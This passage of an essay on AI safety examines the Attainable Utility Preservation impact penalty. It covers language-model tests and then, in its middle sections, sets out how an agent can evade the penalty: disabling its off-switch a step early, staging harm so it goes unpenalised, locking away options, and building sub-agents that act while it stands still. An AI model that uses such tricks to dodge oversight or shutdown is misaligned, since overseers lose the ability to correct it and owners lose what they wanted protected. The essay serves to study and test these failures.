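### Penalties in larger agents

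In a note he added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021, Turner expected AUP to run into trouble with agents that don't physically interact with nearby objects, such as software agents, because their auxiliary Q-values need not reflect distant effects. Tests on language models have since used looser penalties.

Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ during use and keep the form of AUP's penalty, but replace the Q-values with grades. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded each possible action from 0 to 10, with one copy each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between an action's grades and those of a baseline action. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline is the action with the fewest violations.

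In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%, and the reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. In *Pendragon Rising*, the violation rate fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. These are good results for a penalty based on outside opinions, but Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, and those labels determined both the baseline and the score. The graders judged the action itself, so an action that looked harmless could make any number of later goals unachievable without a penalty.

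The same paper includes a gridworld that uses hand-chosen Q-functions as the auxiliary rewards. An agent crosses a grid where eight species live, and each auxiliary reward is for not harming one of them. There are many animals in summer and few in winter. An agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 earned a total reward of 62, while one that adjusted its λ earned 70 at nearly the same violation rate, about 22.5%. The fixed-λ agent waited too long in winter. In summer it waited longer and still did more harm. The eight rewards are separate concerns that all apply at once, so the experiment doesn't test rival readings of a goal.

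*RLVP* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which rewards a language-model agent for the outcome and penalises forbidden steps. On one benchmark, the harm penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, though the small model's task success was near zero with or without it. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high. The approach can't protect unstated wishes, because it works only for rules that somebody has written down and a program can check, such as reading a record before changing it.

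### The experiment that is missing

The closest work to using rival readings of a goal as auxiliary rewards concerns other people's goals. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give an agent a list of possible value functions, with a probability for each, and an extra reward that depends on how good its final state is under them. They note that the list may contain all the value functions a single person might have, so a designer could use it to represent rival readings of one person's instruction. The extra reward can be the average over the list, the worst case, or an average that gives no credit for improving on the starting state.

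*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can take a short cut through a garden, but Alice gets very upset if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her no weight takes the short cut, and one that cares about her a little walks round. An agent that cares about her ten times as much builds a fence, at a cost of 50, and Bob then has to take the long way too. AUP penalises gains in ability partly to discourage such interventions. The example varies how much the agent cares about Alice, but everybody already knows what she wants.

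No published experiment appears to use rival readings of one instruction as AUP's auxiliary rewards, and the agent's world model does not change partway through any of the experiments above.

A small gridworld with the bucket, the pool and an errand on the far side would be enough to fill the gap. The agent would start with a model that has only full and empty buckets, then receive one that distinguishes the original water from other water. The experimenters would write down six readings of "keep the water", put four in the auxiliary set and hide two. They would reveal one of the six at a random step and score the agent with the 2022 formula, repeating this for each reading. For comparison, they would run an agent with no penalty and one with four random auxiliary rewards, each at many values of λ, since a single value could favour either set. In some runs, the primary reward would be one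 of the readings, so the agent couldn't finish without choosing among them. In others, the agent would receive the richer model only after it had started to act, which would show how much a late discovery hurts its performance. The two hidden readings matter most, because if four random rewards protected them as well as the four written readings did, writing the list would have helped only with the readings on it.

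## Ways the penalty misfires or is evaded

The penalty can fail even if the designer has listed every reading the owner could have meant, the robot's model distinguishes the original water from other water, and the weights are sensible. Some harms don't show up when the robot compares acting with doing nothing, and a clever robot can keep others from showing up.

### Harm that arrives a step late

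The learning agent in the 2019 tests disabled its off-switch because its penalty was calculated only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain this with a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step in which the agent is still on. Someone will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at a discount factor of 0.996. They give disabling the switch at the first step a Q-value of 250 and waiting a Q-value of 249, a difference of 1. The true difference may be even smaller, since an agent that waits one step is still on and can disable the switch at the next. The designer wanted to compare staying on with being off, which differ by the full 250.

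A penalty of roughly that size applies at the second step, when waiting leads to shutdown, but the agent avoids it by disabling the switch one step earlier.

The same trick works in the earlier bathwater example, where kicking the bucket was worth 1 − 0.5λ to the robot and the three-step walk about 0.81 − 0.03λ. Suppose the robot can also tilt the bucket, which will then fall into the pool one step later unless the robot rights it. A robot that cared about reading B (only the original water counts) would right it, so tilting hardly changes B's Q-value. Suppose tilting disturbs the water about as much as one step of the walk, for a scaled penalty of 0.01. At the next step the bucket will fall anyway, so kicking it has no penalty. Tilting and then kicking is worth 0.9 − 0.01λ, which beats the walk at every λ.

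The mistake arises because B's Q-value for tilting is the reward the robot could get if it pursued B at every later step, which it does not plan to do.

Turner and colleagues address this with the longer simulation that their planning agents ran. In the off-switch example, the agent is still on at the end of the simulation if it disables the switch and off if it waits, so the scaled penalty is about 1. Finishing the errand also reduced the score by λ in those tests, so at λ = 0.67 an agent that disabled the switch and reached the goal would score about 1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34. It does better by accepting shutdown. Tilting the bucket now has the same scaled penalty as kicking it, 0.5.

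In the 2019 tests, the length of the agent's simulation didn't affect the results as long as it covered the relevant events, which took only a few steps. Detecting a slow leak would require a much longer simulation, and no length would help if the model didn't predict that tilted buckets fall. The repair also makes the robot avoid useful plans that include a step that would be harmful if the robot stopped there. If it has to balance the bucket on the pool's edge for a moment while it opens a gate, the simulation leaves the bucket there until it falls.

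A tester can detect late harm by adding up the unscaled penalties over a whole run and comparing the total with how far each reading's attainable utility has fallen below what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. After the tilt and the kick, the penalties total about 0.2, while attainable utility under B has fallen by 10.

### An agent that limits its own options

The penalty depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can reduce later penalties by making itself unable to do things. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a post by Armstrong, makes this point with the example of a robot whose direct route passes near a button. The robot gets the auxiliary reward for pressing the button, so walking past changes its ability to press it. If the robot first disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past without changing its ability to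 press the button.

In a version with readings, the robot carries messages up and down a corridor forever, and the bucket stands in a room off the middle of it. On one reading of "keep the water", the owner wanted the robot to stand guard, so this reading gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends in the room. The room is one step from the doorway and three steps from either end of the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reading's attainable utility is 9 at the doorway and 7.29 at the ends. It rises and falls on every trip, and the penalties for these changes add up to about 7.7 after discounting, before any scaling.

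Suppose the robot can lock the room permanently by remote control without slowing down. If it does so at the end of the corridor, it incurs a single penalty of about 6.6 and makes the guarding reading impossible to satisfy, so later trips add no penalty under that reading. The robot therefore locks the door, although it was never going to enter the room, and the owner can no longer have the guard she may have wanted. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both the penalty for locking and the total penalty for making the trips without locking.

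Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, calls an agent time-inconsistent if it wants to constrain its own later choices. He considers whether the AUP penalty might cause this because it makes a fresh comparison with doing nothing at every step, or because its Q-values come from optimising over the agent's own future actions. He concludes that the optimising is the cause. A penalty that depends only on states, and not on what the agent could do next, is an ordinary reward function, which gives the agent no reason to constrain its later choices.

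Rohin Shah points out in a comment on the argument that AUP's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. Armstrong's result arises because he treats the restriction as something outside the environment that still changes the penalty. If the designer puts the restriction inside the environment, the state has to record whether the agent has restricted itself, and the agent is then formally consistent. But the penalty now depends on that record, which intuitively it shouldn't. Armstrong makes the same point and calls the two descriptions almost completely equivalent, since the robot that locks the door behaves the same way under both.

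Self-restriction is rarely welcome when the auxiliary rewards are rival readings of the goal, because the agent gives up the abilities that the designer included those readings to protect. It might be welcome in other cases, for instance if an agent that needs more ability for its task gives up the power to use that ability for anything else.

A designer can remove the incentive by having each reading score the state of the water directly, as Nayebi's version of the penalty does. The penalty then no longer distinguishes an empty bucket the robot could refill from one it couldn't. Overman and Bayati also avoid optimising over the agent's future actions, since their scoring functions need not be Q-values, but their graders would have to count locking the door as a loss.

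The telltale sign is that the agent removes abilities its task never uses. A tester can list what the robot can do at the start and end of a run, and check why any ability was lost.

### Building a sub-agent

An agent can also evade the penalty by leaving its own abilities unchanged and handing the work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it builds or empowers. Armstrong made this argument in a series of posts in 2020.

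An *Appendix* to the series contains a gridworld in which a robot must press a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters. Entering one lets the robot jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can't reach without teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. If the penalty is strong enough, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter.

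If there are parts lying nearby, the robot can do better by building a second robot. During construction, the first robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its attainable utility doesn't change. It then does nothing forever, which has a penalty of 0 by definition, while the second robot enters a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The plan is worthwhile if walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

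The sub-agent has to be programmed so that the measurement doesn't change when the first robot activates it. *Subagents and impact measures* has it do nothing for two turns and then act freely. The first robot could reach the red button before the sub-agent moved, so activating the sub-agent doesn't change how soon the first robot could press the button.

Suppose the robot beside the pool programmes a sub-agent to switch itself off if the robot makes any move to guard the water, and otherwise to wait two steps, kick the bucket and run the errand. B's Q-value measures how well the robot would do if it pursued B from the next step on. Pursuing B would make the sub-agent switch itself off and keep the water safe, so B's Q-value stays at 10 and building the sub-agent incurs no penalty. The robot instead stands still, and the sub-agent kicks the bucket. If the primary reward is the same whichever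 robot runs the errand, the first robot gets it without penalty.

Simulating nine steps ahead would expose this sub-agent, but not one that waits ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a ten-step wait reduces the errand's value to about a third, so the robot would rather take the three-step walk. At 0.996, the wait reduces the value by only 4%, and the robot prefers using the sub-agent to any detour much longer than ten steps. A simulation with no time limit would prevent this. *Subagents and impact measures* explains that while the first robot does nothing, the sub-agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to keep protecting the robot's measured abilities. The comparison then works like the inaction baseline, except that it starts when the sub-agent does.

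### Gains and losses under the inaction baseline

Whether a sub-agent can undermine an impact measure depends partly on the baseline. According to Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a sub-agent completely undermines every measure that uses AUP's stepwise baseline. This includes twenty billion questions, an older proposal that penalises changes to a huge list of facts about the world. With the inaction baseline, a sub-agent makes no difference to measures that, like this one, don't mention the agent's abilities.

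When the penalty measures the agent's own ability, the inaction baseline prevents losses of ability better than gains. In Armstrong's main gridworld, the robot starts eight turns from a red button and is penalized for being any closer to it. The direct route to a blue button passes the red one, so the robot has to take a winding corridor of 28 turns. A sub-agent can take the direct route in nine. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the blue button in nine turns is worth 0.39 and reaching it in 28 is worth 0.05, so the robot builds the sub-agent if it can do so in fewer than 19 turns. The penalty doesn't apply when the sub-agent approaches the red button, because the first robot is still eight turns away from it.

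A penalty on lost ability still works when the agent uses a sub-agent. Armstrong considers a robot that has to give its own legs to the sub-agent. The robot can then no longer reach the red button itself, so its measured ability drops and the penalty applies. But if the sub-agent stays obedient, the robot can still order it to go to the red button, so in a real sense the robot keeps the ability.

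This is encouraging for an auxiliary set of readings, whose main purpose is to prevent losses. With the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for as long as B remains unattainable, whether it or its sub-agent kicked over the bucket. To avoid this, the sub-agent would have to keep the original water somewhere the robot could fetch it. The drawback of this baseline is offsetting, but if only losses count and the readings concern the water, much of what the robot undid would be its own damage to the water.

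Other repairs try to detect the sub-agent. One suggestion was an auxiliary reward that rewards any state except the one before the sub-agent existed, so that creating the sub-agent would change that reward's attainable utility. Armstrong replied in the comments that in general this requires a definition of a sub-agent, which he suspects nobody can give. The penalty for creating the sub-agent would also have to exceed the penalties the robot avoids afterwards, and a capable sub-agent can control the rewards very finely. Armstrong illustrates the problem of definition with a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it wanted the button, and the question may make no more sense for a machine whose programme fixes its route.

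An agent may be evading the penalty if it stands still while another machine does its errand. A tester can score the hidden readings in the final state as usual, because the husband's bathwater is gone whichever machine spilled it.

### When the auxiliary goal is the agent's own

Turner commented on the *Appendix* that the sub-agent problem was the main open problem in measuring impact. His answer was to use the primary reward as the only auxiliary goal. The sub-agent could then keep the agent's measured ability to earn that reward low only by actually holding the agent back. The primary reward the agent can attain is also an upper limit on its reward after the penalty is subtracted, so Turner asked why an agent would build such a sub-agent.

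Armstrong answered with a plan in which the sub-agent restrains the agent for only one turn. Suppose the sub-agent will be ready on turn N if the agent builds it without a break. The agent programmes the sub-agent so that, if it is ready on turn N, it restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the primary reward with full power. If it is ready a turn later, it pursues the primary reward at once. Continuing to build and taking a break then lead to the same expected reward at every point, so no step of the construction is penalised. Once the sub-agent is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

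Turner basically agreed that the underlying problem is an agent's power to restrict its own future actions. He noted that the objection had survived all his other improvements, and took this as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than earlier objections, which had usually turned out to be fixable design faults.

Turner's reply doesn't carry over to rival readings. It depends on the agent being unable to sacrifice the measured goal without sacrificing its own. A robot whose primary reward is reading A (any water will do) loses nothing it values if its sub-agent sacrifices reading B. Including A in the auxiliary set alongside B doesn't change this, because the sub-agent can actually preserve A while only appearing to preserve B.

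Using the average of the readings as the primary reward restores part of the reply, because a sub-agent built to earn that average has its own reason to spare the bathwater. If it considers A and B equally likely, kicking the bucket over gains 0.19 by finishing sooner and loses 5, so it walks round even without a penalty. But the average doesn't make it wait for the owner to clarify. If she said "put the water where it belongs" and meant either the roses or the fountain, the sub-agent would pour at once for an expected reward of 5, and her answer would come too late to change where the water went.

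### What people can still do

Even a robot that never tries to evade the penalty preserves only its own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly contrasts AUP and the future-tasks method, which protect the agent's own options, with its own focus on harm to the recipient of the agent's care.

Blocking a doorway can reduce the robot's attainable utility far less than its owner's. In one example, a bucket stands in a side room, and one reading of the goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends beside it. From just outside the room, the robot's attainable utility for that reading is 9. If the robot puts a box in the doorway, it needs one extra step to push the box aside, so the figure falls to 8.1. The owner can't move the box or get into the room, so the attainable utility measured by what she can achieve falls from 9 to 0.

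*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies losses of this sort. An AI assistant helps one person, the user, in a space shared with another, the bystander. The paper measures empowerment, which is how much a person's actions determine the state of the world some steps later. Technically, it is the mutual information between the person's sequence of actions and that later state. If a bystander is equally likely to turn left or right and each choice leads to a different place, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant has blocked the corridor so that she ends up in the same place either way, it is 0.

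An assistant disempowers a bystander if her total empowerment over time, with later steps discounted, is lower than it would have been beside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Yang and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this. A trade-off is an action that raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least some threshold and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. η is how much more often the assistant makes trade-offs than the reference does, added up over the states it visits. If η × δ exceeds the most the bystander could gain from the assistant's other behaviour, she loses overall. With η = 5 and δ = 0.5, she loses at least 2.5 from the extra trade-offs, so she is still worse off if she can gain at most 2 elsewhere.

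Assistants that could move boxes were trained to increase a user's empowerment in randomly generated gridworlds with boxes and walls. The user and a bystander each walked to a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when they reached it. Depending on the conditions, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the worlds. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layouts.

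These assistants had no AUP penalty, so the percentages don't measure how often AUP would fail. But the penalty would not have counted the bystander's loss as such. Yang and colleagues add that measures based on which states are reachable can miss cases where a state is still possible but no longer depends on anything the bystander does.

Penalising lost empowerment has drawbacks of its own. Turner and colleagues object that an agent's empowerment is too sensitive to how its actions are encoded. Empowerment is also intractable to compute exactly in large worlds. And it gives no special weight to the bathwater, so an owner who loses access to it but gains a few more places to walk may end up with more empowerment than before. Empowerment resembles a set of random goals in this respect, so it would supplement the readings rather than replace them.

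A tester can measure the owner's loss under each reading in a gridworld. After the robot finishes, she gives control to a simulated owner with human abilities and scores how well the owner can satisfy each reading without the robot's help. If a reading scores 10 for the robot and 0 for the owner, the robot has kept the option for itself.

Two further studies suggest what an agent gives up when its choices account for other people's interests. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes protecting the recipient a constraint, so the agent pursues its own objective only through actions that satisfy it. No errand, however urgent, could then justify losing the bathwater, whereas under AUP a large enough reward could always outweigh the penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. On favours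 designed as traps, penalising this harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount. The results suggest that an automatic check that reports downstream errors can instead help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. Such feedback might help the bucket's owner too, but only with damage the robot can still repair.

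### Agents that learn from a reward

The arguments about sub-agents and locked doors concern an agent that searches for the plan that earns the most reward after the penalty. Turner later came to doubt that trained systems work this way. He added a note at the top of his posts on AUP, calling it a misconception that reward functions specify goals and comparing a reward to a learning rate for each piece of training data.

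The doubt matters little for the 2019 planning agents, which calculated the penalty for each action before choosing, or for the table-based learner, which, given enough exploration, converges on the values that the AUP reward defines. It matters much more for neural networks such as those in the SafeLife experiments, because the penalty shapes the network during training, and the trained network then acts without calculating any penalty.

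Suppose that in training the original water was always in a tin bucket and other water always in a plastic one. The penalty reduces the reward whenever the robot kicks a tin bucket, so training may produce a robot that avoids tin and will kick the husband's bathwater if the owner has moved it to a plastic tub. This can happen even if the readings were correct and the designer computed the penalty correctly at every step. The penalty also has no effect on training if the robot never happens to kick a bucket.

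However, a trained network doesn't necessarily search for loopholes, and it may never come across a sub-agent that switches itself off on cue. Training is more likely to produce simpler tricks by accident and then strengthen them. At λ = 0.67, a robot that happens to tilt the bucket and then kick it earns about 0.89, compared with 0.79 for walking round, so the trick will tend to become more frequent. If reward rises during training while the recorded penalties stay low, testers should watch what the robot is doing.

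A designer can make the penalty depend less on what the robot has learned by applying it when the robot chooses an action, as Overman and Bayati do with their graders. The robot proposes several actions, a separate model estimates each reading's Q-value after each one, and the penalty counts directly against the proposals, so the robot doesn't need to have learned to take the readings into account. But the separate model is usually a trained network too, and it may also have learned to look for tin. To check, the tester has to put the original water in a container that neither network encountered in training and compare the estimated Q-values with the true ones.
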